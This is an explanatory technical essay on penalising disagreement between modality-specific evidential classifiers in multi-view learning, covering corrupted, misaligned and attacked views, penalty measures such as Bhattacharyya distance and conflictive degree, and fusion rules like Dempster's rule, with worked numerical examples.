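# Penalising disagreement between modality-specific classifiers: design, meaning and effect on robustness

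## Views, modality-specific classifiers and unreliable inputs

Multi-view classification is the branch of machine learning that classifies things using several sources of information about each one. An automated vehicle may observe the same object with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A recommender system may use both the text and the pictures in a customer's review. Usually the sources support the same answer, and together they describe the object better than any of them does alone.

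Sometimes a system's sources conflict. Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, give the example of a food post whose text is about sauce while its pictures show a burger. During training, designers can add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, that penalises the system whenever its sources lead to different predictions. Once the system is in use, they can treat a difference between predictions as a warning that one source has gone wrong. Both practices measure disagreement between predictions, but it is far from obvious that they are compatible, or that either makes a system more robust to bad inputs.

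A *view* is one source of information about an instance, the single thing to be classified. It can be a sensor, a modality such as text or sound, or a separate set of features. Of the six datasets that Xu and colleagues use, only CUB, which pairs bird photographs with written descriptions, combines two modalities. In the other five, the views are different sets of numerical features describing the same images or video clips. An experimenter can damage one of these sets and leave the rest intact, although a real fault such as a dirty lens would affect them all.

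A *modality-specific classifier* takes a single view as input and outputs a prediction. A *fusion rule* combines the outputs of several such classifiers into one. *Disagreement* is a measured difference between two classifiers' predictions on the same instance, and a *disagreement penalty* is a loss term that increases with disagreement.

### Combining features or combining decisions

Not every system with several views contains classifiers that can disagree. The survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* (2017) distinguishes early fusion from late fusion. Early fusion joins the features of all the views, often by concatenating them, and trains one model on the result. This is simpler, and the model can learn from low-level interactions, such as a sound that coincides with a lip movement. Late fusion trains a separate model on each modality and combines their decisions by averaging, voting, weighting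 or using another learned model, but it loses the low-level interactions. Hybrid systems use both methods.

Only late and hybrid fusion produce separate predictions to compare. Early fusion merges the contradiction between "sauce" and "burger" into a single set of features, so the designer sees one answer and no record of the conflict. In *Navigating Conflicting Views*, Lu, Buntine and colleagues (2024) object to joint representations on similar grounds, arguing that a system that relies on them alone cannot fully take in what each view contributes. Separate classifiers therefore lose interactions between modalities, but they make disagreement measurable.

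### Corrupted, misaligned and attacked views

A view can be unreliable because it is corrupted, misaligned or under attack. Researchers expect each fault to change the predictions in a different way.

A *corrupted view* has lost content to noise, blur, occlusion or sensor failure. Christoudias, Urtasun and Darrell (2012), in *Multi-View Learning in the Presence of View Disagreement*, describe a typical case in which one sensor malfunctions temporarily while the others work normally. If the damage is severe, the class can no longer be recovered from that view. Ideally, the classifier then outputs low confidence, so the fusion rule discounts it. Mild noise may not lower confidence in this way. When Xu and colleagues added noise to half of the CUB test instances, uncertainty at the lowest noise level had almost the same distribution as for normal instances, and it rose only as the noise grew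 stronger.

A *misaligned view* is undamaged but belongs to another instance or class. Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, show a scene whose colour image and text both fit "bathroom" while the depth image fits "bedroom". A good depth classifier should output "bedroom" with high confidence, which is correct for its own input. The expected result is a confident prediction that contradicts the other views, and confidence alone gives no reason to discount it in fusion. Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to judge which view is the good one in this situation. With only two views, disagreement shows that there is a conflict but not which view is misaligned. A third view can break the tie, provided that the majority is right.

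An *attacked view* carries a small perturbation that an adversary has chosen to cause an error. In a single-view attack the other views stay clean, but they do not protect the system by default. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports that standard multimodal models for action recognition, object detection and sentiment analysis, with three modalities per task, are vulnerable to a worst-case perturbation of any one modality.

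A classifier's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input has been attacked, because the attack can change the confidence too. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked several classifiers designed to report their own uncertainty. They used projected gradient descent, which changes an input in small steps that increase the classification error while keeping it close to the original. Although these attacks were designed only to change the label, the classifiers were often about as certain of the altered inputs as of the originals, or more certain. One picture of a frog was classified as a "deer" or a "bird" with certainty as high as before, or higher. The same researchers also built attacks that target the uncertainty estimate directly. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view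 Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one randomly chosen view in a multi-view system. Accuracy fell, and the reported uncertainty also fell, to well below its level on clean data. Disagreement with the clean views may still reveal such an attack, but an adaptive attacker, who knows about the disagreement check, can try to suppress the disagreement as well.

Views can also disagree when none of them is faulty. Christoudias and colleagues studied recordings of people answering yes-or-no questions and noted that people often say "yes" without nodding. Lu and colleagues imagine a ship approaching an iceberg, where the captain sees only the tip and a dolphin sees the mass under the water. Neither view is faulty, but the dolphin's minority view is the one that matters. A measure of disagreement alone cannot distinguish such a case from a broken sensor.

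### Evidence, belief and uncertainty

The distinction between an unsure view and a contradictory one is useful only if the classifier's output can show it. A conventional neural network ends in a softmax function, which turns raw scores into class probabilities that add up to one. If a three-class network outputs one third for each class, it may have detected no evidence for any class or strong, equal evidence for all three, and the probabilities don't distinguish these cases.

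Softmax outputs also tend to be overconfident. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) gradually rotated a handwritten "1" and fed it to a standard network, which classified it with high probability as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. Their own method, evidential classification, produced sharply higher uncertainty from about 50 degrees onwards. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to several views by giving each its own evidential classifier, and much of the later work on disagreement builds on it.

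An evidential classifier outputs one non-negative number per class, the *evidence* eₖ for class k. The change to the network is small: a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, takes the place of the softmax. The evidence then sets the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Little evidence gives a flat distribution, in which almost any set of class probabilities remains plausible, and a lot of evidence for one class gives a sharp peak. For K classes the arithmetic is as follows:

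- Dirichlet parameter for class k: αₖ = eₖ + 1
- Dirichlet strength: S = the sum of all αₖ
- Belief in class k: bₖ = eₖ / S
- Uncertainty mass: u = K / S
- Probability of class k: pₖ = αₖ / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty mass *u* add up to one, and together they form an *opinion*. The uncertainty mass is the part not assigned to any particular class. With no evidence, every belief is zero and *u* is one.

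With three classes and evidence (12, 0, 0), the parameters are (13, 1, 1), so S is 15. Belief in the first class is 12/15 = 0.8, and the uncertainty mass is 3/15 = 0.2. The probability of the first class is 13/15, or about 0.867. It exceeds the belief because converting the opinion to probabilities splits the uncertainty mass equally among the three classes, which gives 0.8 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.867.

Han and colleagues illustrate the method with three other inputs to a three-class problem. Here they are beside the worked case.

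| Evidence | S | Belief in first class | Uncertainty mass | Probability of first class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0, 0) | 15 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.867 |
| (40, 1, 1) | 45 | 0.889 | 0.067 | 0.911 |
| (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001) | about 3 | about 0 | about 1 | 0.333 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 18 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The bottom two rows have equal probabilities, but the uncertainty mass is near one in the first and only 0.167 in the second, a difference that softmax cannot show. However, evidence of (5, 5, 5) favours no class, yet its uncertainty mass is lower than that of (12, 0, 0), which clearly favours one. The formula depends on the total evidence and the number of classes and ignores how the evidence is divided, a limitation that Duan and colleagues criticise. A low uncertainty mass therefore indicates that there is plenty of evidence, but not that the evidence favours one class.

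The evidence needed for a given opinion also depends on the number of classes. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, a belief of 0.8 with uncertainty 0.2 takes 40 units of evidence, while the same opinion with three classes takes 12.

Training examples are not labelled with a correct amount of evidence, so the network has to learn the amount indirectly. One part of the loss rewards evidence for the true class. Another part, phased in during training, pushes evidence for the wrong classes towards zero. Two papers give reasons to doubt the result. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) prove for a wide class of these methods that training fits the output to a target that does not depend on the number of training examples. The uncertainty therefore does not vanish even with unlimited data, whereas a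 measure of missing knowledge should. They conclude that the methods work more like detectors of inputs unlike the training data. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the standard penalty does not directly limit evidence for the true class, so the network can become overconfident by assigning too much of it.

This is less of a problem for multi-view systems than it sounds, because a detector of unfamiliar inputs is roughly what one wants for a badly corrupted view. It does not help with a misaligned view, which looks entirely familiar.

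### Penalty, weight and alarm

Papers on conflicting views use disagreement for three different purposes, often within one method and under one name.

As a *training penalty*, disagreement is added to the loss and shapes the classifiers before anyone uses them. Xu and colleagues train only on normal instances, so their penalty teaches agreement on clean data. It is meant to prevent false conflicts, in which the views are fine but one classifier makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues add a similar term but train on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. They aim to make the classifiers give similar predictions despite that particular kind of damage.

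As a *weight at prediction time*, disagreement changes how much each view counts towards the answer and leaves the classifiers themselves as they are. The case for adjusting weights instance by instance is that quality varies: Han and colleagues point out that a magnetic resonance image may be enough to diagnose one patient while another needs a positron emission scan. Duan and colleagues lower a view's weight both when it is uncertain and when its prediction lies far from those of the other views. They need both signals, since a misaligned view would pass a test of uncertainty alone. (They also write of "penalising" conflicting views in training, but mean something else by it. Suspect views count for less in the loss, and nothing punishes the classifiers for disagreeing.)

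When disagreement is used as an *alarm*, it marks an instance as suspect, and a person or another part of the system decides what to do about it. Christoudias and colleagues used it to clean training data. Their method compares the views statistically, flags pairs that probably show different things, and enforces agreement only on the rest. On a synthetic problem, ordinary co-training, in which classifiers label examples for one another, began to break down once more than 40% of the samples were in disagreement. With the filter, learning still succeeded at up to 90%. Xu and colleagues object that many applications cannot discard suspect instances. A vehicle has to make a decision about the object in front of it, so they want each decision to come with an indication of how reliable it is.

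Disagreement between classifiers can warn of an unreliable input, and penalising it in training may remove part of that warning, though not all of it. Each modality-specific classifier receives only its own view, so the picture classifier cannot learn to copy the text classifier's answer. It will still tend to classify a picture of a burger as a burger when the attached text is about sauce. But training does affect which features a classifier relies on and how much evidence it outputs. If a depth classifier often disagrees with the camera classifier, sometimes correctly, training can reduce the penalty by making it ignore the features that cause the disagreement. It will then be less likely to disagree when the camera is at fault. Lu and colleagues also warn that when most views are wrong, a penalty may pull the correct minority towards the majority.

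The opposite outcome is also possible, and Xu and colleagues count on it. Disagreement is useless as a warning if it occurs on a large share of ordinary instances. If the penalty removes mainly those false conflicts, the remaining disagreement is a better sign of a real fault. The outcome depends on whether disagreement falls faster on sound inputs or on faulty ones.

Finding out requires training two systems with the same fusion rule, one with the penalty and one without, and comparing their disagreement on both sorts of input. Xu and colleagues did part of this. After training with the penalty, they replaced the content of one of six views in a set of handwritten digits. That view clearly conflicted with the others, so the penalty had not removed all warning of the change. However, their plot covers only the penalised model, so it doesn't show how strong the warning would have been without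 the penalty.

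## How disagreement penalties are built

A disagreement penalty starts from a measure of how far apart two predictions are. This measure determines which changes to a classifier lower the penalty. Under some measures, the two predictions have to move closer together, while under others, one classifier can lower the penalty just by outputting less evidence. The designer must also add up the measurements when there are more than two views, set the penalty's weight relative to the rest of the loss, and choose which data to apply it to.

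### Squared differences

The earliest penalties come from semi-supervised learning, in which a designer has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Nobody needs to know the right label to check whether two classifiers agree, so a penalty on disagreement puts the unlabelled examples to use. In the mid-2000s researchers began adding the squared difference between the classifiers' outputs to the loss, under the name of co-regularisation. Yu, Krishnapuram and colleagues (2007), in *Bayesian Co-Training*, already described it as the dominant strategy for learning from views that should agree. *Multi-view Laplacian Support Vector Machines* (2013) gives the formula for any number of views:

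- Penalty = the sum, over all examples i and all pairs of views j and k, of [fⱼ(xᵢ) − fₖ(xᵢ)]²

Here fⱼ(xᵢ) is the score that the classifier for view j gives to example i, positive for one class and negative for the other. Penalising disagreement relies on the assumption that each view is enough on its own to learn a good classifier. If so, good classifiers for different views will mostly agree, and training can rule out combinations that don't.

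Scores of this kind have no upper limit, so the squared difference between them can be a poor measure of disagreement. *Multi-View Learning over Structured and Non-Identical Outputs* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2008) gives two cases in which the squared difference is 1. With scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the classifiers choose different classes. With scores of 1,000 and 1,001, they choose the same class and both are practically certain.

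Yu and colleagues derived the squared penalty from a model in which each view's output equals a hidden consensus function plus random error, with a variance σ² that differs from view to view. The probability of the outputs under this model yields the squared penalty, with a separate weight for each pair of views, proportional to 1/(σⱼ²σₖ²). If two of three views have a variance of 1 and the third has a variance of 4, each pair that includes the third view gets a quarter of the weight of the pair that excludes it. The model can estimate these variances from data, so a noisy view has less influence on the others. However, each view has a single variance for all instances, so a camera that is usually reliable keeps its high weight even when mud covers the lens.

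Yu and colleagues point out a limit of the same model. Its consensus is a weighted average, so it can never be higher than the highest value from a single view. If a radiologist sees evidence of cancer in both a CT and an MRI image, each at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two together should make her more certain than 0.6, perhaps 0.8. Pulling views towards a common value is the wrong model when their evidence adds up in this way.

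### Comparing probabilities

Ganchev and colleagues compared probabilities instead of scores. If classifier A gives class k the probability pₖ and classifier B gives it qₖ, their penalty is the Bhattacharyya distance:

- B = −log Σₖ √(pₖqₖ)

The Bhattacharyya distance is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows without limit as their overlap approaches zero. If a logistic function turns the scores from the earlier example into probabilities, the distance is 0.031 for the pair 0.5 and −0.5 and practically zero for the pair 1,000 and 1,001. Ganchev and colleagues place their penalty between the squared difference and the exponential penalty of CoBoosting, an older two-view method. CoBoosting imposes almost no penalty when the classifiers agree on the class, however different their confidence, but its penalty grows exponentially when they confidently disagree. The Bhattacharyya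 distance grows only linearly in that situation, so a few extreme disagreements have less influence on training.

Their training procedure applies the penalty by forming a compromise distribution for every unlabelled example, proportional to √(pₖqₖ), and then retraining both classifiers towards it. If A outputs (0.867, 0.067, 0.067) and B gives one third to each class, the compromise is (0.643, 0.178, 0.178), so retraining makes B more confident and A less confident.

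Gupta and Sarawagi (2010), in *Joint Structured Models for Extraction from Overlapping Sources*, warned that flattening a strong classifier's output to match a weak one's satisfies this penalty, because the Bhattacharyya distance is zero for any two identical distributions. They proposed a term that, written as a penalty, is −log Σₖ pₖqₖ. It is lowest when both distributions put all their probability on the same class. For the A and B just described, it equals 1.10. Flattening A to match B leaves it at 1.10, while sharpening B to match A lowers it to 0.27. Either change reduces the Bhattacharyya distance from 0.18 to zero.

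The Jensen–Shannon divergence is another way to compare two distributions. It uses entropy, H, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

- E = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

If A and B confidently predict different classes, each prediction has low entropy, but their average is spread over both classes and has high entropy, so E is large. With logarithms to base 2, E ranges from 0 to 1 bit. *Multi-label Co-regularization for Semi-supervised Facial Action Unit Recognition* (2019) used this penalty on two classifiers that detect facial action units, the small muscle movements that make up an expression. *Trusted Multi-View Deep Learning with Opinion Aggregation* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2022) applied it to evidential classifiers and named it opinion entropy.

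Liu and colleagues' opinion entropy compares only the class probabilities of two opinions and ignores how much evidence supports them. It is therefore zero between evidence of (5, 5, 5) and no evidence at all, because both give the three classes equal probability.

### Adding certainty

Xu and colleagues brought the uncertainty mass back in. Their conflictive degree multiplies a distance by the certainty of both classifiers:

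- Distance: d = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|
- Joint certainty: (1 − u_A)(1 − u_B)
- Conflictive degree: c = d × (1 − u_A)(1 − u_B)

The certainty factor makes sense for measuring conflict. A classifier that finds no evidence in a badly damaged view does not contradict the other classifier, so the conflictive degree is zero whatever the other one outputs. The degree reaches one only if both classifiers are fully certain and choose different classes. Wang and colleagues later used the same distance as a penalty but left out the certainty factor.

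If A has evidence (12, 0, 0) and B has (0, 12, 0) in a three-class problem, their probabilities are (13/15, 1/15, 1/15) and (1/15, 13/15, 1/15). The differences are 12/15, 12/15 and 0, so the distance is 0.8. Both uncertainty masses are 0.2, so the joint certainty is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the conflictive degree is 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512.

Halving B's evidence to (0, 6, 0) raises its uncertainty mass to one third, though B still predicts the second class. The distance falls slightly to 0.756, the joint certainty falls to 0.533, and the conflictive degree falls to about 0.403.

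The table gives all five measures for these two cases and two more. A's evidence is (12, 0, 0) in every row. The squared difference here uses probabilities instead of scores, and the Bhattacharyya distance uses natural logarithms.

| Evidence of B | Squared difference | Bhattacharyya distance | Opinion entropy (bits) | Distance | Conflictive degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 12, 0) | 1.280 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
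| (0, 6, 0) | 1.079 | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.756 | 0.403 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.427 | 0.180 | 0.229 | 0.533 | 0 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.089 | 0.047 |

Halving B's evidence lowers every measure, because less evidence also flattens B's probabilities. The conflictive degree falls by 21% and the Bhattacharyya distance by 22%, but the plain distance falls by only 6%. When B has no evidence (third row), the conflictive degree is zero, while the other four measures remain above zero because A is confident and B is not.

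Xu and colleagues wanted one measure that would both keep the classifiers consistent during training and show a user how strongly the views conflict. The measure does not count a view without evidence as a conflict, which is useful to the user. But when the measure is used as a loss, a classifier can avoid the penalty by producing no evidence.

A measure can also be insensitive to confidence. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification*, multiply the two classifiers' beliefs class by class, add up the products, divide by the product of their total beliefs and subtract the result from one. The amount of evidence cancels out, so if one classifier has no evidence for the second class, the conflict is 1 whether the other has evidence (0, 12, 0) or (0, 6, 0). However, two classifiers with identical evidence (6, 6, 0) get a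 conflict of 0.5, because each one's belief in the first class counts as conflicting with the other's belief in the second. Tian and colleagues use the measure only to combine predictions, and their training loss contains no disagreement term.

### From one pair to the whole loss

With more than two views, Liu, Xu and Wang and their respective colleagues all add up the pairs in the same way. For V views:

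- Penalty = 1/(V − 1) × the sum, over every view and every other view, of the disagreement between them

This sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. With two views, the penalty is therefore twice the disagreement, so the example above adds 1.024 to Xu and colleagues' loss rather than 0.512. With V views, the penalty is V times the average disagreement per pair.

The factor 1/(V − 1) keeps the penalty from growing as views are added. If one view differs from all the others by c and the others agree perfectly, the penalty is 2c with either three or six views. Without the factor, it would be 10c with six views. With the factor, an even split of six views, three against three, gives a penalty of 3.6c.

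When the classifier for one of six views disagrees with the other five, it takes part in all five conflicting pairs, while each of the others takes part in only one. The penalty therefore pushes the dissenter to change roughly five times as hard as any member of the majority, regardless of which side is right. This is how a penalty may pull a correct minority towards a mistaken majority, as Lu and colleagues warn.

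The penalty is one term among several, and the papers surround it with different ones:

- Liu and colleagues: classification loss of the fused prediction + λ × penalty
- Xu and colleagues: classification loss of the fused prediction + β × the sum of the classification losses of the single views + γ × penalty
- Wang and colleagues, in pretraining: classification loss of the fused prediction + the sum of the classification losses of the single views + penalty

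Liu and colleagues train the individual classifiers only through their combined output and the penalty. They restrict the weight λ to between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues have no adjustable weight, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Ganchev and colleagues chose the weight for one of their experiments by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out parts of the training data.

Penalty weights from different papers are not comparable because the measures have different scales. Opinion entropy, the plain distance and the conflictive degree cannot exceed 1 for a pair of views, whereas the Bhattacharyya distance has no maximum. A weight of 0.5 is mild for one measure but could be severe for another.

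A paper's description does not always make clear whether its method penalises disagreement. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion*, write that they train their networks by minimising conflicts between views. However, their loss contains only the classification losses of the fused prediction and of each single view. The method handles conflict in its fusion rule, through a learned discount factor for each view, so any robustness it shows is not evidence for a disagreement penalty.

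Ganchev and colleagues separated the effect of training with the penalty from the effect of combining classifiers in a small test, in which classifiers sorted names into types using either the name itself or the words around it. With 500 labelled examples, a single classifier scored 74.0%. Combining two classifiers trained without the penalty gave 74.4%, and training them jointly with the penalty gave 76.4%. Most of the gain on these undamaged inputs therefore came from the joint training.

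### Clean, attacked and mismatched training data

The same penalty formula can serve different purposes depending on the data. Xu and colleagues train only on normal instances and expect their penalty to remove false conflicts by making the classifiers focus on information the views share. Any conflict that appears in use should then come from the input.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, each view must contain enough information to identify the class. Otherwise its classifier will disagree with the others even on normal data, and training cannot fix that. Second, the agreement must generalise from the training instances to new ones. A large network can memorise its training set and agree with the other classifiers on every instance in it, but still disagree with them on new normal data, which brings back the false conflicts.

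Wang and colleagues' training data also include attacked instances. When an attack changes one classifier's prediction, the penalty pulls that prediction back towards those of the other views. It also pulls the clean views' predictions towards the mistaken one, and only the classification losses, which use the true label, counteract this. The aim is almost the reverse of Xu and colleagues', because if the attacked view gives the same answer as the rest, there is less disagreement with which to detect the attack.

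In a third setting, the training data contain mismatched views that are not marked as such. A penalty is then hard to justify, since it can push the classifiers to give the same answer for a picture of a bedroom and a description of a bathroom. Gupta and Sarawagi met this problem when they trained models for different websites to agree on text that appeared on several sites, because two pages can share a word without being about the same thing. They therefore grouped whole records that looked like duplicates and enforced agreement only on the longest passages those records shared. They concluded that the quality of the set of items on which agreement is enforced limits even the best joint training.

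Duan and colleagues also work with data that contain mismatched views, but they lower the weight of suspect views in the loss instead of penalising disagreement. To identify these views, they first train a network until it overfits. They then raise the learning rate sharply and let it decline over several cycles, which moves the network between overfitting and underfitting, and record the loss of each view of each instance. Mismatched views tend to have higher losses because they are harder to learn. A statistical model uses the average losses to estimate the probability that each view is clean. Finally, they train a new network from scratch, giving full weight to views that are probably clean and weighting the others in proportion to that probability.

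### How the penalty can fall without better classifiers

Training can lower a disagreement penalty without improving any classifier. A classifier can output less evidence or copy the predictions of a stronger view, or all the classifiers can settle on the same wrong class. The analysis below is based on the formulas, so it shows which of these shortcuts the other loss terms block but not how often a real network takes them. The papers that propose the penalties do not measure that frequency.

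Lowering a classifier's confidence can reduce the penalty even when the classifier is right. If A's evidence is (12, 0, 0), B's is (0, 12, 0) and the second class is correct, halving B's evidence makes B a worse classifier. In Xu and colleagues' loss, this change lowers the penalty by 2 × (0.512 − 0.403), or 0.218, multiplied by the weight γ, but it raises the classification losses. For an evidential classifier, the main part of that loss is ψ(S) − ψ(α), where S is the Dirichlet strength, α is the parameter of the true class and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. For B it rises from 0.148 to 0.268. Since Xu and colleagues fuse the views by averaging their evidence, the loss of the fused prediction also rises, from 0.802 to 1.187. With β at 1, the total increase is 0.504, so halving the evidence reduces the overall loss only if γ is above about 2.3.

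If the first class is correct instead, B is wrong, and halving its evidence lowers both the classification losses and the penalty, as a designer would want. The shortcut is harmful only where a classifier is right, and there the classification loss counteracts it unless the penalty's weight is large.

The labels do less to counteract the penalty when a view can narrow down the possible classes but not identify the correct one. Xu and colleagues describe two observers, one of whom cannot tell red from green, watching someone draw black, white, red and green balls. They use the example to argue about fusion, but it is also a good test of the penalties. If the ball is red, the observer with normal vision might have 12 units of evidence for red, and the colour-blind one 6 for red and 6 for green. The colour-blind observer's opinion is as good as it can be, and it excludes black and white. Yet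 the conflictive degree is 0.211, and it would fall to zero if that observer had no evidence. The plain distance and opinion entropy are instead lower for the "red or green" opinion (0.375 and 0.155 bits) than for no evidence (0.563 and 0.243 bits).

The classification loss only partly prevents this, because one of its terms penalises evidence for wrong classes, including the 6 units for green. With that term at full strength, the colour-blind view's loss is 3.02 with 6 units of evidence for each of the two colours, 1.59 with 1 unit for each, and 1.83 with none. The classification loss therefore also favours a large cut in evidence, but not a cut to zero. On such data, using the conflictive degree is therefore likely to make the less informative view more uncertain than its content warrants.

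Ganchev and colleagues offer a remedy devised for classifiers with different sets of labels. For example, one program may tag words as nouns or verbs while another also distinguishes singular from plural nouns. Their method merges the finer labels into common groups and penalises disagreement only between groups. If one merges red and green, both observers give the merged class a probability of 14/16, and the penalty disappears without any loss of evidence. However, the designer has to know in advance which distinctions a view cannot make.

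Imitating a stronger view is harder to prevent. B cannot see A's input, but it can learn to reproduce A's answers from anything in its own input that accompanies them in the training data, such as the background of a photograph. If A is nearly always right on the training set, its answers almost always match the labels, so B's classification loss encourages this imitation just as the penalty does. A term that limits the complexity of the classifiers discourages it, because memorising accidental features takes large parameters. Ganchev and colleagues include such a term. The losses of Liu, Xu and Wang and their colleagues do not, although an engineer can achieve something similar by shrinking the parameters a little at every training step.

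Liu and colleagues' loss has another weakness. They fuse views by adding their evidence, and the classification loss depends only on the total. If A has evidence (12, 0, 0) and B has none, the classification loss is the same as if each had (6, 0, 0), but the opinion entropy is 0.229 bits in the first case and zero in the second. Training therefore favours an equal split of the evidence even if B's view contains nothing useful, in which case B can supply its half only by relying on accidental features. The formula has no classification loss for each single view, so no term encourages A to keep its 12 units.

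On labelled data, the classification loss discourages agreement on a wrong class more strongly than it discourages the other shortcuts, although this one looks like the most serious. Suppose again that the second class is correct and that B switches from (0, 12, 0) to A's mistaken (12, 0, 0). Xu and colleagues' penalty falls by 1.024 times γ, but with the term against wrong evidence at full strength, B's own classification loss rises from 0.148 to 5.98. The switch would therefore lower the total loss only if γ were extremely large.

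On unlabelled data, nothing directly stops two classifiers from minimising the penalty by agreeing on a wrong class or by assigning every example to the same class. The only protection is indirect. The classifiers must also fit the labelled examples, and classifiers that do so may give sensible answers on the unlabelled ones. Gupta and Sarawagi's term guards against flattened predictions but not against shared errors, because its value is just as low when both classifiers are confident in the same wrong class as when they are both right.

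A falling penalty during training is therefore ambiguous. Recording each view's accuracy and average evidence on held-out data can reveal some of the shortcuts. If evidence falls while accuracy stays constant, this suggests that the classifiers have become less confident without improving. Imitation is harder to detect because the held-out data may contain the same accidental features. It shows up only when those features change, for instance when the same objects appear against new backgrounds.

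## How disagreement is used when a prediction is made

A disagreement penalty applies only during training, so the fusion rule determines how the system handles a new input. If the views conflict, a system can give one of them less weight, discount its evidence, report more uncertainty, or decline to answer. The three best-known fusion rules for evidential classifiers respond mainly to the amount of evidence rather than to conflict, and two of them produce the same uncertainty whether the views agree or contradict each other.

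### Three rules for combining evidence

Han and colleagues combine opinions with Dempster's rule, which comes from a mathematical theory of evidence that Dempster and Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. If classifier A has belief aₖ in class k and uncertainty u_A, and B has belief bₖ and uncertainty u_B, the rule is:

- Conflict: C = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs of different classes i and j
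- Fused belief in class k: (aₖbₖ + aₖu_B + bₖu_A) / (1 − C)
- Fused uncertainty: u_A × u_B / (1 − C)

C measures how much belief the two classifiers place on incompatible classes. The rule discards that part and scales up the rest to sum to one. In the earlier case, A has evidence (12, 0, 0) and B has (0, 12, 0). Each has a belief of 0.8 in the class it favours and an uncertainty of 0.2, so C is 0.64 and 0.36 remains. The fused belief in each of the two classes is 0.16/0.36, or 0.444, and the fused uncertainty is 0.04/0.36, or 0.111.

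Lu and colleagues show that the same rule has a simpler form in terms of evidence, which makes it easy to compare with the other two. For each class, with K classes in total:

- Dempster's rule: e = e_A + e_B + e_A × e_B / K
- Accumulation, which Liu and colleagues use: e = e_A + e_B
- Averaging, which Xu and colleagues use: e = (e_A + e_B) / 2

The table applies them to the conflicting pair and to a pair that agrees, in which both classifiers have evidence (12, 0, 0).

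| Rule | Fused evidence, conflict | Uncertainty, conflict | Fused evidence, agreement | Uncertainty, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | (12, 12, 0) | 0.111 | (72, 0, 0) | 0.040 |
| Accumulation | (12, 12, 0) | 0.111 | (24, 0, 0) | 0.111 |
| Averaging | (6, 6, 0) | 0.200 | (12, 0, 0) | 0.200 |

With Dempster's rule and with accumulation, the combined uncertainty after a flat contradiction is lower than either classifier's uncertainty alone. Averaging leaves the uncertainty at 0.2. Only Dempster's rule gives different uncertainties for conflict and agreement, and even the higher of the two is well below 0.2.

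Dempster's rule is often criticised for giving odd results when conflict is high. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2024) traces this criticism to a 1979 paper by Zadeh. *Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2025) repeats it, warning that results are unreliable unless the training losses are well designed. The odd results come from the rule's product term. Suppose classifier A has evidence (90, 0, 14) for three classes and classifier B has (0, 90, 14). Dempster's rule gives about (90, 90, 93), so the third class wins, although each classifier has more than six times as much evidence for another class. Accumulation gives (90, 90, 28). If both views are sound, the third class is a defensible answer because it is the only one that both support. If one view is misaligned,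 the third class may fit neither the instance nor the misaligned view.

Dempster's rule guarantees that uncertainty falls as views are added, although Liu and colleagues also object that it does not. In its evidence form, the rule adds everything that accumulation adds, plus a product that cannot be negative, so its uncertainty is never higher than accumulation's. The guarantee itself is of doubtful value, because adding non-negative numbers always increases the total, and uncertainty therefore falls however badly the views conflict. Liu and colleagues also prove that accumulation reduces the prediction error, but the proof covers only evidence added for the correct class, so it does not apply to a view that supports a wrong one.

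The choice between adding and averaging evidence depends partly on whether the views are independent. Bezirganyan and colleagues note that adding suits independent sources, because each contributes something new. Xu and colleagues intend averaging for dependent opinions. Six sets of features computed from one image are hardly independent, so adding their evidence counts much of the same information six times.

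Switching between these two rules changes the reported uncertainty but not the answer, since a sum and an average rank the classes in the same order. If a system that averages is more accurate than one that accumulates, the cause must therefore lie in training, where the fusion rule affects the loss. The only exception is a system that averages more than two views one after another, because the result then depends on their order. In an example from Bezirganyan and colleagues, three views have 3, 5 and 10 units of evidence for a class. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 7, the reverse order gives 5.25, and the true average is 6. Xu and colleagues write their rule as such a sequence but implement it as an average pooling layer, which would avoid the problem if it averages all the views at once.

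### Does uncertainty rise when views conflict?

Proposition 2 in Xu and colleagues' paper shows that adding an opinion raises the uncertainty if the new opinion is more uncertain than the original and lowers it if the new opinion is less uncertain, whether or not the two opinions agree. This is narrower than what they state they prove, which is that uncertainty increases for conflicting instances.

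In the earlier example, A has evidence of (12, 0, 0) and an uncertainty of 0.2. Averaging this evidence with a contradictory (0, 6, 0) raises the uncertainty to 0.25, and so does averaging it with an agreeing (6, 0, 0). Averaging it with a more confident contradiction, (0, 27, 0), lowers the uncertainty to 0.133. Bezirganyan and colleagues prove that the fused uncertainty is always the harmonic mean of the separate uncertainties, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them.

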